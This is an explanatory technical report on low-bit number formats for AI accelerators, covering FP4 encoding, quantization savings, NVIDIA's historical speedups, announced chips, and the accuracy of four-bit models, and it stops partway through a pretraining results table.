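# Whether AI accelerators can gain from number formats below four bits

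## What fewer bits can save in an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a processor built mainly to multiply large matrices, which is most of the work in a neural network. Each number in those matrices is stored as a pattern of bits, and a number format defines the value of each pattern. Rounding a model's numbers to a shorter format, called quantization, makes the model less exact but lets the chip store less data, move less data and do simpler multiplications. Data-center accelerators now multiply numbers as short as four bits, after a long run of speedups that came partly from shorter formats. Whether three, two or one bits would bring a further gain depends first on which of these savings is sought, because they do not all have the same requirements.

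### Weights, activations and the cache

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every user and prompt. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from each input, layer by layer. A typical layer multiplies the activations for a batch of tokens by a matrix of weights and passes the result on.

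Patel (2024), in *Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles*, gives the size of one such multiplication in GPT-3: a matrix of 2,048 by 12,288 activations times a matrix of 12,288 by 49,152 weights. For each number in the result, the chip multiplies 12,288 activations by 12,288 weights, pair by pair, and adds up the products. One multiplication whose product goes into a running sum is a multiply-accumulate, and this one layer operation contains about 1.2 trillion of them. Each has two operands, an activation and a weight, and the two need not have the same format. (The running sum needs a longer format than either, since thousands of small products go into it.)

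The third kind of number to store is the keys and values used in attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with every earlier one. The serving software keeps the earlier tokens' keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them each time. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text, and every conversation has its own. It can take more memory than the weights. *PackKV* (2025) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model with a text of 100,000 tokens, where the cache takes 50 GB and the weights take 14 GB.

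### How four bits stand for a number

Four bits can form 16 patterns. An integer format assigns them to evenly spaced values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. A floating-point format works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent (a power of two), and the rest, called the mantissa, hold the fraction. Its values are closer together near zero and further apart away from it, which suits neural networks because most of their numbers are near zero.

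The usual four-bit floating-point format, FP4, has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, hence its other name, E2M1. The industry standard for it is the work of Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*. If E is the number in the exponent bits (0 to 3) and M the mantissa bit, the magnitude is 2^(E−1) × (1 + M/2) when E is above zero, and M/2 when E is zero. That yields these 16 codes:

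| Code | Value | Code | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 1000 | −0 |
| 0001 | 0.5 | 1001 | −0.5 |
| 0010 | 1 | 1010 | −1 |
| 0011 | 1.5 | 1011 | −1.5 |
| 0100 | 2 | 1100 | −2 |
| 0101 | 3 | 1101 | −3 |
| 0110 | 4 | 1110 | −4 |
| 0111 | 6 | 1111 | −6 |

FP4 has 16 codes, but two stand for zero, so it has 15 distinct values. All are multiples of one half, so doubling any of them gives a small whole number. *Cruella* (2026), a design for a low-bit multiplication unit, uses this to treat FP4 values as five-bit integers. Each bit removed halves the number of codes, leaving eight at three bits and four at two. Ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or +1, carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits each.

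FP4's largest value is 6 and its smallest nonzero value is 0.5, a ratio of only 12 to 1. A model's numbers vary far more than that, so each small group of neighbouring values shares a scale factor, called a block scale. In the standard's four-bit format, MXFP4, 32 values share one eight-bit scale, which is always a power of two.

For brevity, suppose a block contains only 0.02, −0.11, 0.3 and 0.85. The standard sets the scale by taking the largest power of two that does not exceed the biggest magnitude, here 0.5, and dividing it by 4, the largest power of two in FP4. The scale is therefore 0.125. Dividing the four numbers by it gives 0.16, −0.88, 2.4 and 6.8, and the nearest FP4 values are 0, −1, 2 and 6. Multiplied by the scale again, they become 0, −0.125, 0.25 and 0.75. The smallest number has been rounded to zero, and the largest has been reduced to the maximum the format can represent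 at this scale. If the block also contained a value of 24, the scale would rise to 4 and all four original numbers would round to zero, which is why blocks are kept small.

Scales take up space too. A block of k elements with d bits each and a scale of w bits occupies w + kd bits, so an MXFP4 block takes 8 + 32 × 4 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per value. *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* describes a variant from the chip maker NVIDIA, NVFP4, in which 16 values share an eight-bit scale that need not be a power of two. This takes 4.5 bits per value, and a further scale for the whole matrix adds almost nothing. Smaller blocks fit the local values better but need more scale bits per value, which can cancel the saving from shorter elements. For example, three-bit elements with an eight-bit scale for every eight values take four bits per value.

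So the bits that a number occupies in memory, its storage width, include its share of the scale. The multipliers see something narrower. For two blocks with scales X and Y and elements p and q, the standard defines the dot product as

X × Y × (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p₃₂q₃₂).

To multiply two MXFP4 blocks, the chip multiplies their four-bit elements, adds up the products and applies the scales once at the end. The arithmetic width is the width of the operands that enter the multipliers. Here it is 4 bits, compared with a storage width of 4.25 bits. This difference is trivial, but it can be much larger when a chip stores a number in one format and converts it to a longer one just before multiplying.

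Two methods can put a model into a short format. Post-training quantization rounds a finished model, often using a small sample of text to choose the rounding. Quantization-aware training trains or fine-tunes the model with the rounding in place, so that the weights adapt to it. Patel describes the second method as generally more effective and more expensive. The chip saves the same amount with either method if the resulting formats are the same.

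### Prefill and decode

How much a shorter format helps depends on whether arithmetic or memory limits the chip's speed, and that changes while the model produces a single answer. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt at once. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for all of those tokens, so the multipliers stay busy and arithmetic usually limits speed. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. For a single user, the chip uses each fetched weight in only one multiply-accumulate before it has to fetch that weight again for the next token. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that memory can deliver, then limits speed, and most of the multipliers sit idle.

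Operators reduce the weight traffic per token by batching, or generating the next token for many users in the same pass, so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. Batching doesn't reduce the cache traffic per token. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, every sequence in the batch has its own cache, so attention in decode remains limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size.

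*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates the time a computation takes as the larger of its arithmetic time (operations divided by the chip's operations per second) and its data-transfer time (bytes divided by the chip's bytes per second). With 16-bit numbers on the chapter's example Google accelerator, arithmetic takes longer than fetching a weight matrix only when the batch exceeds about 240 tokens. A long prompt easily exceeds that size, but decoding for a handful of users falls far short of it.

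### Three savings from a shorter format

The same figures can be used to estimate each saving separately. The example chip does 197 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or twice as many 8-bit operations, counting a multiply-accumulate as two. It reads about 820 billion bytes per second. The matrix in this example has 8,192 by 8,192 weights, or about 67 million. Each time below is either the time to do the arithmetic or the time to read the weights, whichever is longer. The times leave out activation traffic, which is smaller.

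| Weights stored in | Both operands multiplied in | Memory for the matrix | Time for 1 token (decode) | Time for 2,048 tokens (prefill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 16 bits | 134 MB | 164 µs | 1,395 µs |
| 8 bits | 16 bits | 67 MB | 82 µs | 1,395 µs |
| 8 bits | 8 bits | 67 MB | 82 µs | 698 µs |

Storing the weights in eight bits instead of 16 halves the memory they take up and the time for a decode step, even though the chip still multiplies in 16 bits. It does not speed up prefill. *W4A16 Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication on Decoupled Architecture* (2026) similarly notes that combining four-bit weights with 16-bit activations (W4A16) reduces the pressure on memory but not the amount of computation. Speeding up prefill requires shorter activations as well. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of ways to transform a model's numbers so that rounding them loses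 less information, treats four-bit activations as a separate gain on top of four-bit weights, one that helps in prefill and in large batches.

Both operands must be narrow to reduce the multiplier's work. A multiplier built for 16-bit operands does the same work when one of them began as an eight-bit number, because the chip has already widened it. NVIDIA's Blackwell instructions follow the same pattern at lower widths. According to the programming guide *Blackwell SM100 GEMMs*, the instructions that accept any mix of four-, six- and eight-bit operands all run at one rate, and only instructions restricted to pairs of four-bit operands run at double that rate.

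A designer could instead build a multiplier for operands of unequal length, which is the one real qualification to the rule. Patel compares an integer multiplier to long multiplication because an n-bit multiplier performs roughly n additions of n bits each, so its work grows with n². By extension, multiplying n bits by m bits takes about n × m units of work, so a multiplier for two-bit weights and eight-bit activations would need 16 units, the same as one for two four-bit numbers. On this rough count, which leaves out the adders and the handling of scales, two-bit weights take less work to multiply than FP4 only if the activations stay at about four bits. Ternary weights are a special case because multiplying by −1, 0 or +1 means subtracting, skipping or adding.

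Batching limits how much speed a chip gains from moving fewer bytes. When the example chip stores weights in eight bits and multiplies in 16, How To Scale Your Model puts the crossing point at a batch of 120 tokens, half its value with 16-bit weights. The same formula gives 60 tokens for four-bit weights and 30 for two-bit weights. Above the crossing point, arithmetic limits the chip's speed, so shorter weights no longer make it faster. When both operands shrink to eight bits, the crossing point stays at about 243 tokens because arithmetic and traffic speed up together. Short storage alone therefore helps a lightly loaded chip most. A heavily loaded chip gains less from short weights, but a shorter key-value cache would still help it because batching does not reduce the cache traffic for each sequence.

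The remaining saving, in memory capacity, does not depend on speed. Ma and Patterson note that memory capacity determines the minimum hardware that can hold a model. For example, a model of 100 billion weights fills 200 GB at 16 bits and needs four chips with 64 GB of memory each. At 4.25 bits it fills 53 GB and fits on one chip, leaving 11 GB for caches. At 2.25 bits (two-bit elements with the same scales) it fills 28 GB and leaves 36 GB, more than three times as much room for caches. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that memory, rather than arithmetic, limits how many requests a chip can serve at once, so the extra room allows more users per chip or longer texts. It also allows larger batches, which can raise throughput indirectly.

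### Two questions about going below four bits

The question of whether formats can shrink further is then really two. Can storage width fall below four bits, and can arithmetic width?

A chip could store weights in two bits today without any new multipliers. If the two-bit codes stand for values that FP4 also contains, such as −1, 0 and 1, then converting them to FP4 loses nothing, and the existing four-bit circuits can multiply them. The chip would move fewer bytes and hold a larger model, but it would do the same number of multiplications per second. The model only has to remain accurate after its weights are rounded, and software can do that rounding once, in advance, which leaves time to do it carefully.

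Arithmetic below four bits requires more than storage does. The model has to tolerate rounding in its activations as well as its weights, and the chip has to round those activations as it runs, on inputs not known in advance. The chip also needs narrower multipliers that save enough area and energy to matter next to the scaling and summing circuits around them. Good results with two-bit or ternary weights therefore don't establish that arithmetic below four bits is worthwhile. The reverse inference is safer, because if a model works with three-bit operands on both sides of the multiplication, a chip can also store those operands in three bits each, plus the space their scales take up.

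## How much past speedup came from shorter number formats

In 2012, when researchers had just begun to use NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) for neural networks, the chips did most of their arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. NVIDIA's current GPUs multiply four-bit numbers and do several thousand times as many operations per second. Shorter formats account for part of that increase. The size of that part matters for forecasts because the formats have already been halved three times, from 32 bits to four, and can be halved only twice more, to one bit.

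The speedup of NVIDIA's chips is unusually easy to analyze because the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has twice broken it down by cause in public talks.

### Peak rates from Volta to Rubin

A format's name gives its type and its length in bits. FP32 and FP16 are 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point formats, INT8 is an eight-bit integer format, and BF16 is a 16-bit floating-point format with a wider range than FP16. A chip's peak rate is the number of operations it would complete per second if all its multipliers were busy. One teraFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations per second, and one petaFLOPS is a thousand teraFLOPS.

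The early figures come from the slides of Dally's talk *Deep Learning Hardware* (2022). The Kepler GPU reached 3.95 teraFLOPS in FP32 in 2012. Pascal reached 10.6 in FP32 and twice that in FP16 in 2016. Volta reached 125 teraFLOPS in FP16 in 2017 because it was the first generation with tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction.

The rest of the table covers tensor cores. Dally gives the rates for Volta and Ampere, and *RTX ON*, by the NVIDIA engineer Burgess, gives those for Turing. The Hopper rates come from a later talk by Dally, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). The Blackwell Ultra rates come from *End-to-End 4-Bit Training*, an account by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab of training a model on these chips. The Rubin rates come from NVIDIA's specification sheet.

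| Generation and chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta V100 (2017) | 125 | none | none |
| Turing (2018) | 114 | 228 | 455 (INT4) |
| Ampere A100 (2020) | 312 | 624 | 1,248 (INT4) |
| Hopper H100 (2022) | 1,000 | 2,000 | none |
| Blackwell Ultra GB300 (2025) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 (NVFP4) |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 (NVFP4) |

These figures are in trillions of operations per second. All are dense rates, which means the chip carries out every multiplication. NVIDIA also publishes sparse rates, which are usually twice as high. They apply when software has set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, so the chip can skip half the multiplications.

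From Volta to Rubin, the best dense rate rose 280-fold. That is the product of a 32-fold rise in the 16-bit rate and the 8.75-fold speed advantage of Rubin's four-bit format over BF16. By this count, most of the gain since 2017 would have come without any shorter format.

### Dally's two breakdowns

In a 2023 talk, Dally compared Kepler's 3.94 teraFLOPS with the H100's sparse eight-bit rate of 4,000, a gain of about 1,000-fold in roughly ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to sparsity. *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's account of the talk for Nvidia, gives the same four factors.

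He updated the breakdown in a lecture at the National University of Singapore in May 2026, after NVIDIA had moved to four bits. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, gives a total speedup of about 5,000-fold in 12 years, including 32-fold from formats, threefold from manufacturing, twofold from sparsity and twofold from putting two dies, or pieces of silicon, in one GPU package. The total matches the B200, the first Blackwell chip. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* lists the B200's FP4 rate as 10 petaFLOPS, which sparsity would double to 20, about 5,000 times Kepler's rate.

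The factors multiply, so their shares have to be measured on a logarithmic scale, most simply in doublings. The total gain of 1,000-fold is about ten doublings. Shorter formats contributed a 16-fold gain, or four doublings, which is 40% of the total. In the later breakdown, they contributed five of 12.3 doublings, or 41%.

| Cause | Factor to 2023 | Share of doublings | Factor in the 2026 lecture | Share of doublings |
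|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | about 13 | 30% |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Two dies per GPU | 1 | 0% | 2 | 8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | about 5,000 | 100% |

The 13 in the table is what remains after dividing 5,000 by the other factors, because Dally gave no number for instructions in the lecture. Using the earlier figure of 12.5 instead gives a total of 4,800, so the two accounts roughly agree.

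The instruction gain is nearly as large as the gain from formats, but it cannot happen again. By Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, a GPU spends about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) fetching and decoding each instruction and collecting its operands. A single 16-bit multiply-accumulate takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead was 20 times the useful work. Volta's matrix instruction does 64 multiply-accumulates at once for 110 picojoules, plus the same 30 of overhead. This cut the energy per multiply-accumulate from 31.5 to 2.2 picojoules, about 14-fold, and nearly all of the saving came from reduced overhead. In the 2026 lecture, Dally put the overhead in current GPUs at about 11%, so removing it entirely would now bring a gain of little more than a tenth.

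Manufacturing has also improved less than the process names suggest. The names went from 28 to 4 nanometres, a sevenfold change, but Dally measured a threefold gain in performance per watt. He added that the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than threefold over the same period.

### How firm the 40% is

The 16-fold figure depends on the rule that a multiplier's work grows with the square of the operand length. Dally reasons that each halving of the length cuts the energy of a multiplication to a quarter, so the two halvings from 32 bits to eight give a factor of 16. On Dally's slides, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an eight-bit one takes 0.2, which fits the rule. Floating point fits a little less closely, with 3.7 picojoules at 32 bits and 1.1 at 16.

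However, peak rates rose more slowly than that when only the format changed. Pascal ran FP16 at twice its FP32 rate, and Turing, Ampere and Hopper all ran eight-bit numbers at twice their 16-bit rate. Together, these two halvings give a fourfold speedup, or two doublings, which is only 20% of the doublings up to 2023. This is probably because a chip also has to deliver the operands to its multipliers. Dally says the energy needed to move a number is proportional to its number of bits, so halving the bits saves half of that energy rather than three quarters.

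If shorter formats account for only a factor of 4, another fourfold gain remains unexplained. Higher power use probably explains some of it. The slides list 300 watts for Kepler and 700 for the H100, but neither breakdown includes a factor for power. With 4 for formats and 2.3 for power, all the factors multiply to about 580, which is still short of 1,000. The factor of 4 for formats is therefore probably too low, or some other cause is missing.

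Dally's 2026 total of 32 for number formats raises a similar doubt. He puts the gain at fourfold for each of the steps to 16 and eight bits and almost fourfold for the step to four bits, which would multiply to nearly 64. A total of 32 implies only a doubling from eight to four bits, the same as the B200's ratio of 10 petaFLOPS in FP4 to 5 in FP8.

The dense rates from Volta to Rubin give another estimate, which requires no assumption about multipliers. The rate rose 280-fold, and FP4's 8.75-fold advantage over BF16 on Rubin accounts for 38% of the doublings in that gain. The same calculation gives only 25% for Volta to Hopper, when the operands went from 16 bits to eight and the rate rose 16-fold.

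Attributing 40% of the past speedup to shorter number formats is defensible, but that figure is best read as the high end of a range that starts near 20%. The same uncertainty affects any forecast for two-bit arithmetic. If the multiplier's energy use determines the speedup, another halving could increase speed up to fourfold. The last halving on NVIDIA's chips doubled speed at first, and brought a larger gain only after the company redesigned the chip to favour FP4.

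### Why a shorter format need not double the rate

That redesign is visible in the GB300's rates of 2.5 petaFLOPS in BF16, 5 in the eight-bit block format MXFP8 and 15 in NVFP4. The rate doubles from 16 bits to eight, then triples from eight to four. Thinking Machines Lab points out that BF16 takes 3.6 times as many bits to store as NVFP4, but NVFP4 runs up to six times as fast.

The newer chip reaches 15 petaFLOPS in FP4, up from 10 on the B200, but bit width can't explain the increase because both chips have the same formats. Tom's Hardware lists both with two dies, the same manufacturing process and 5 petaFLOPS in FP8. The INT8 rate, however, fell from 5 quadrillion operations per second to 0.33 quadrillion. NVIDIA seems to have taken silicon from INT8, which fewer customers needed, and used it for FP4. The 1.5-fold increase thus came from a decision about what to put on the chip, although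 it looks like a gain from shorter numbers in a table of peak rates.

Rubin goes further. Its INT8 rate is 0.25 quadrillion operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, compared with 17.5 quadrillion in FP8, a 70-fold difference between two eight-bit formats. Rubin even multiplies 16-bit floating-point numbers 16 times as fast as eight-bit integers. Its rate rises 4.4-fold from BF16 to FP8 and doubles from FP8 to FP4, whereas on the GB300 the larger gain came from the step from FP8 to FP4.

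A shorter format does not always speed up arithmetic. Amazon's Trainium3 chip reaches 2.517 petaFLOPS in both FP8 and FP4, according to Tom's Hardware, so four-bit numbers save memory on it but don't make multiplication faster. NVIDIA lists the same rate for FP6 and FP8 on Rubin, which suggests that the chip feeds six-bit numbers through eight-bit multipliers. If a designer supports three-bit formats by feeding them through four-bit multipliers, they will run at the speed of FP4. A higher rate would need circuits that take advantage of the missing bit.

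Peak rates are also only an upper limit. In training its Inkling 2 Small model, Thinking Machines Lab used NVFP4 in most of the heavy layers for the forward pass, in which the model computes its output, and kept MXFP8 for the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the weights. NVFP4 has three times the peak rate of MXFP8, but pretraining in the lab's largest jobs ran only 8% faster than it would have with MXFP8 throughout, which is the gain from tripling the speed of about a ninth of the work. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model generates a great deal of text, ran 20% faster. Other companies may do better, particularly in serving finished models, but a format with twice the peak rate of FP4 would also speed up only part of the work.

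### The INT4 and one-bit modes of 2018 to 2020

NVIDIA's products had four-bit and one-bit multipliers six years before Blackwell. The tensor cores of the Turing generation added INT8 and INT4 modes. *The NVIDIA Turing GPU Architecture Deep Dive* (Oh, 2018) lists 2,048 INT8 or 4,096 INT4 operations per clock cycle for each processor core block, two and four times the FP16 rate. The T4, a 70-watt Turing card for data centers, had peak rates of 65 trillion operations per second in FP16, 130 trillion in INT8 and 260 trillion in INT4, according to its datasheet (NVIDIA, 2019).

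Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Announces Tesla T4 GPUs With Turing Architecture* reported that the T4 also had an experimental one-bit mode, INT1. If the two codes stand for −1 and +1, multiplying two numbers only requires checking whether their bits match, and adding up the products only requires counting the matches. So at least one data-center product could multiply numbers shorter than four bits well before large language models became a business.

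The next generation, Ampere, kept the four-bit mode. Dally lists the A100 at 1,248 trillion dense INT4 operations per second, exactly twice its INT8 rate, and 2,496 trillion with sparsity. The H100 dropped the mode, and the lowest-precision rates Dally gives for it are FP8 and INT8. Customers lost little speed, since the H100's dense eight-bit rate of 2,000 trillion was 60% above the A100's INT4 rate. Blackwell brought back four-bit arithmetic as FP4. Blackwell Ultra and Rubin then cut INT8, the remaining integer mode, to a small fraction of its former speed.

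The one-bit mode appears even less in published rates. Dally's rates for Ampere stop at INT4, and neither his slides on Hopper nor NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin list a one-bit rate.

INT4 seems to have found few users, although the evidence is indirect. Oh warned at the launch that only some networks tolerate such low precision. NVIDIA promoted the mode in a post titled *INT4 Precision Can Bring an Additional 59% Speedup Compared to INT8*, a gain well below the rated 100%. To keep the accuracy acceptable, the engineers had to train the network for 15 more passes over the data with the rounding in place. They added that it was "early days for INT4". When Dally charted the progress of NVIDIA's chips in 2022, he entered the A100 at its sparse INT8 rate, even though its INT4 rate was twice as high.

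Between INT4 and NVFP4, the way numbers are scaled changed more than the multiplier did. Dally credits two methods. The first is a better choice of the format's range. A scale wide enough for a few outliers wastes most of the 16 codes on values that rarely occur. Cutting the outliers off at a lower maximum adds some error for them but leaves finer steps for everything else. Dally says that with the best cutoff, four bits are almost as accurate as six would be without one. The second method gives each block of numbers its own scale factor, instead of using one for a whole layer of the network. He considers this worth about another bit.

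A two-bit or three-bit format could follow the same course, with circuits arriving before the numerical method that makes them useful. This is not guaranteed, though. Researchers have had access to the one-bit mode since 2018, and NVIDIA has not given its successors a prominent place in its data-center products.

### Announced chips and their narrowest multipliers

NVIDIA, Amazon and Huawei have published planned arithmetic rates for chips due as late as 2028. These rates show how the companies expect to use chip area, since engineers settle a chip's design years before it goes on sale.

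Rubin's best-known performance figure is 50 petaFLOPS in NVFP4. In 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described this as a dense rate more than triple that of Blackwell Ultra. NVIDIA's current specifications list 50 as the sparse rate and 35 as the dense rate, which is 2.3 times Blackwell Ultra's. NVIDIA explains that Rubin can compress some activations into a sparse form while it runs, so that part of attention needs fewer multiplications. This gain comes from skipping multiplications, and the operands still have four bits.

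Amazon's next chip, Trainium4, is due in the second half of 2027. Amazon first aimed for at least six times Trainium3's FP4 performance and three times its FP8 performance, Converge Digest reported. Because Trainium3 runs both formats at the same speed, meeting these targets would make Trainium4 about twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8. In December 2026, Amazon raised the target for computing performance from sixfold to tenfold, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). If the new figure refers to FP4, as the old one did, the chip will reach about 25 petaFLOPS. *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI* (Diamant, 2026) describes hardware in Trainium4 that encodes four-bit data more efficiently, but this concerns how the chip stores numbers.

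Huawei rates its Ascend 950 chips at 1 petaFLOPS in FP8 and 2 in MXFP4. Its 2025 plans, summarised in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, double both rates with the Ascend 960 and again with the Ascend 970. The 960 will add HiF4, Huawei's own four-bit format, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. In September 2026, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that one version, the 960PR, would have double the FP4 performance Huawei had led people to expect. That would be about 8 petaFLOPS.

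| Chip | Available | Narrowest arithmetic format | FP4 rate (petaFLOPS) | FP8 rate (petaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | NVFP4 | 35 dense, 50 sparse | 17.5 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2025 | FP4, at the FP8 rate | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Amazon Trainium4 | late 2027 | FP4 | about 25 (inferred) | at least 7.5 (first target) |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026 | MXFP4 | 2 | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | 2027 | FP4, including HiF4 | 4 (first target), about 8 for the 960PR (inferred) | 2 (first target) |
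| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 | FP4 | 8 (first target) | 4 (first target) |

No chip in the table has a published rate for multiplying numbers shorter than four bits. The three companies are instead adding more four-bit multipliers, and two of them are working on better ways to encode a number in four bits. This suggests they regard FP4 as the format to build around for the next two years or so, but it is weaker evidence about 2029 and after.

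When a questioner in Singapore asked what would follow FP4, NVIDIA's Dally said he couldn't discuss some things because they would appear in upcoming GPUs, but that "you can go quite a bit less than four bits". He also expected the next step to be harder than the earlier ones. He has better information than almost anyone outside the company, but also an interest in sounding confident about its future products. The one technique he named was arithmetic coding, a form of data compression that can bring the average below one bit per symbol. This saves memory and traffic, but a chip has to decode the symbols before it can multiply them. The example therefore supports shorter storage but doesn't show whether NVIDIA intends to build narrower multipliers.

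## How accurate four-bit models are in practice

Rounding to fewer bits adds error, so formats below four bits are practical only if four-bit models still have accuracy to spare. Published four-bit results on one mathematics benchmark range from no measurable loss to a loss of 19 points. Part of that spread arises because some developers rounded only the weights, which tests four-bit storage, while others also rounded the activations, as four-bit arithmetic requires.

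### DeepSeek-R1 after rounding to NVFP4

DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. NVIDIA took the R1-0528 version, whose weights are in FP8, and converted it to NVFP4 by post-training quantization. It rounded the weights and activations of the linear layers, which multiply activations by a weight matrix. NVIDIA's first version left one matrix in each attention layer unrounded, but its second version rounded that matrix as well.

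| Benchmark | Subject | FP8 | NVFP4, first version | NVFP4, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many fields | 85 | 84.2 | 84 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 81 | 80.0 | 80 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 77 | 76.3 | 77 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 40 | 40.1 | 44 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 98 | 98.1 | 98 |
| AIME 2024 | Harder competition mathematics | 89 | 91.3 | 88 |

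No score drops by more than one point, which agrees with the loss of 1% or less that NVIDIA advertises for this model. The mean of the six scores is 78.3 in FP8, 78.3 in the first four-bit version and 78.5 in the second.

The first version's gain on AIME, which NVIDIA also cites, is probably noise. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the second version scored slightly below FP8. The four-point rise on SciCode is probably noise too. The FP8 column is labelled "AA Ref", probably for the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so differences in test set-up could hide a one-point loss or create the appearance of one. MATH-500 is also too easy for this model to show much difference between the formats.

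NVIDIA converted only the linear layers inside the model's main blocks to NVFP4, which shrank the model about 1.6-fold, from eight bits per parameter to an average of about five. Converting the whole model to NVFP4, which uses 4.5 bits per parameter, would have shrunk it 1.8-fold.

### Models released in four bits by their makers

Several developers now release models already in four-bit form. Most are mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer holds many sets of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The experts make up most of the model's size, so rounding them saves the most memory.

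| Model | Four-bit parts | Wider parts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Expert weights, in MXFP4 | Remaining weights |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Expert weights, in INT4 | Activations, remaining weights |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Expert weights and the keys of the attention indexer, in MXFP4 | Expert activations, attention weights and main cache (8 bits), router (16 bits) |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines Lab) | Expert layers in the forward pass, in NVFP4 | Other layers, backward pass |
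| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines Lab) | Most weights, in NVFP4 | Last four layers, in MXFP8 |

*Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts in gpt-oss hold over 90% of its parameters. OpenAI trained them with four-bit rounding in place, and the 120-billion-parameter version fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory.

Moonshot AI also used quantization-aware training for Kimi K2 Thinking, but chose the integer format INT4. *INT4 vs FP4* (2025), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says Moonshot chose INT4 because the company and many of its customers use NVIDIA's Ampere and Hopper chips, which can't multiply FP4 numbers. Hopper dropped the INT4 mode, so on those chips the four-bit weights reduce memory use and memory traffic but don't speed up the arithmetic.

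*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. In a late stage of training, DeepSeek rounded the expert weights and the indexer to MXFP4. The indexer selects the earlier tokens that attention should examine, and the chip multiplies its queries and keys entirely in FP4. During training, software expands the expert weights from FP4 to FP8 without loss. This works because FP8 has two more exponent bits than FP4, enough to absorb the differences between neighbouring block scales if these are modest. DeepSeek checked that its weights meet that condition.

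According to DeepSeek's report, DeepSeek-V4 stores its experts in MXFP4, a four-bit format. In the set-up that *MLIPS* (2026) describes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran on four GB300 chips, and the activations entering its experts had eight bits. Blackwell multiplies four-bit weights by eight-bit activations at the FP8 rate, so the experts, which are the largest part of the model, took up less memory but didn't run at the four-bit rate. Huang and colleagues give the format as NVFP4 and write that DeepSeek-V4 also computes its experts in four bits, which doesn't match this set-up.

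Thinking Machines Lab ran the expert layers of Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters, with four-bit multiplications from the start of pretraining to the last stage of reinforcement learning. The lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a smaller model with 26.4 billion parameters. It takes up about 20 GB, or six bits per parameter, although most of its weights are in NVFP4.

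Four-bit models can achieve competitive benchmark scores. On DeepSWE v1.1, a test of software engineering, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) lists 72.1% for Inkling 2 Small, 77.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 60% to 69% for three other open models. These scores are weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by rounding to four bits, because nobody has published a 16-bit version of either of the top two models. Differences in training data and size could easily outweigh a loss of two or three points from the format.

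### Pretraining in four bits

For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model twice on the same 10 trillion tokens, once in FP8 and once mostly in NVFP4. For most of the run, the NVFP4 model's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's. The gap widened to slightly over 1.5% near the end, when NVIDIA reduced the size of the training steps.

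| Average score | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Commonsense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

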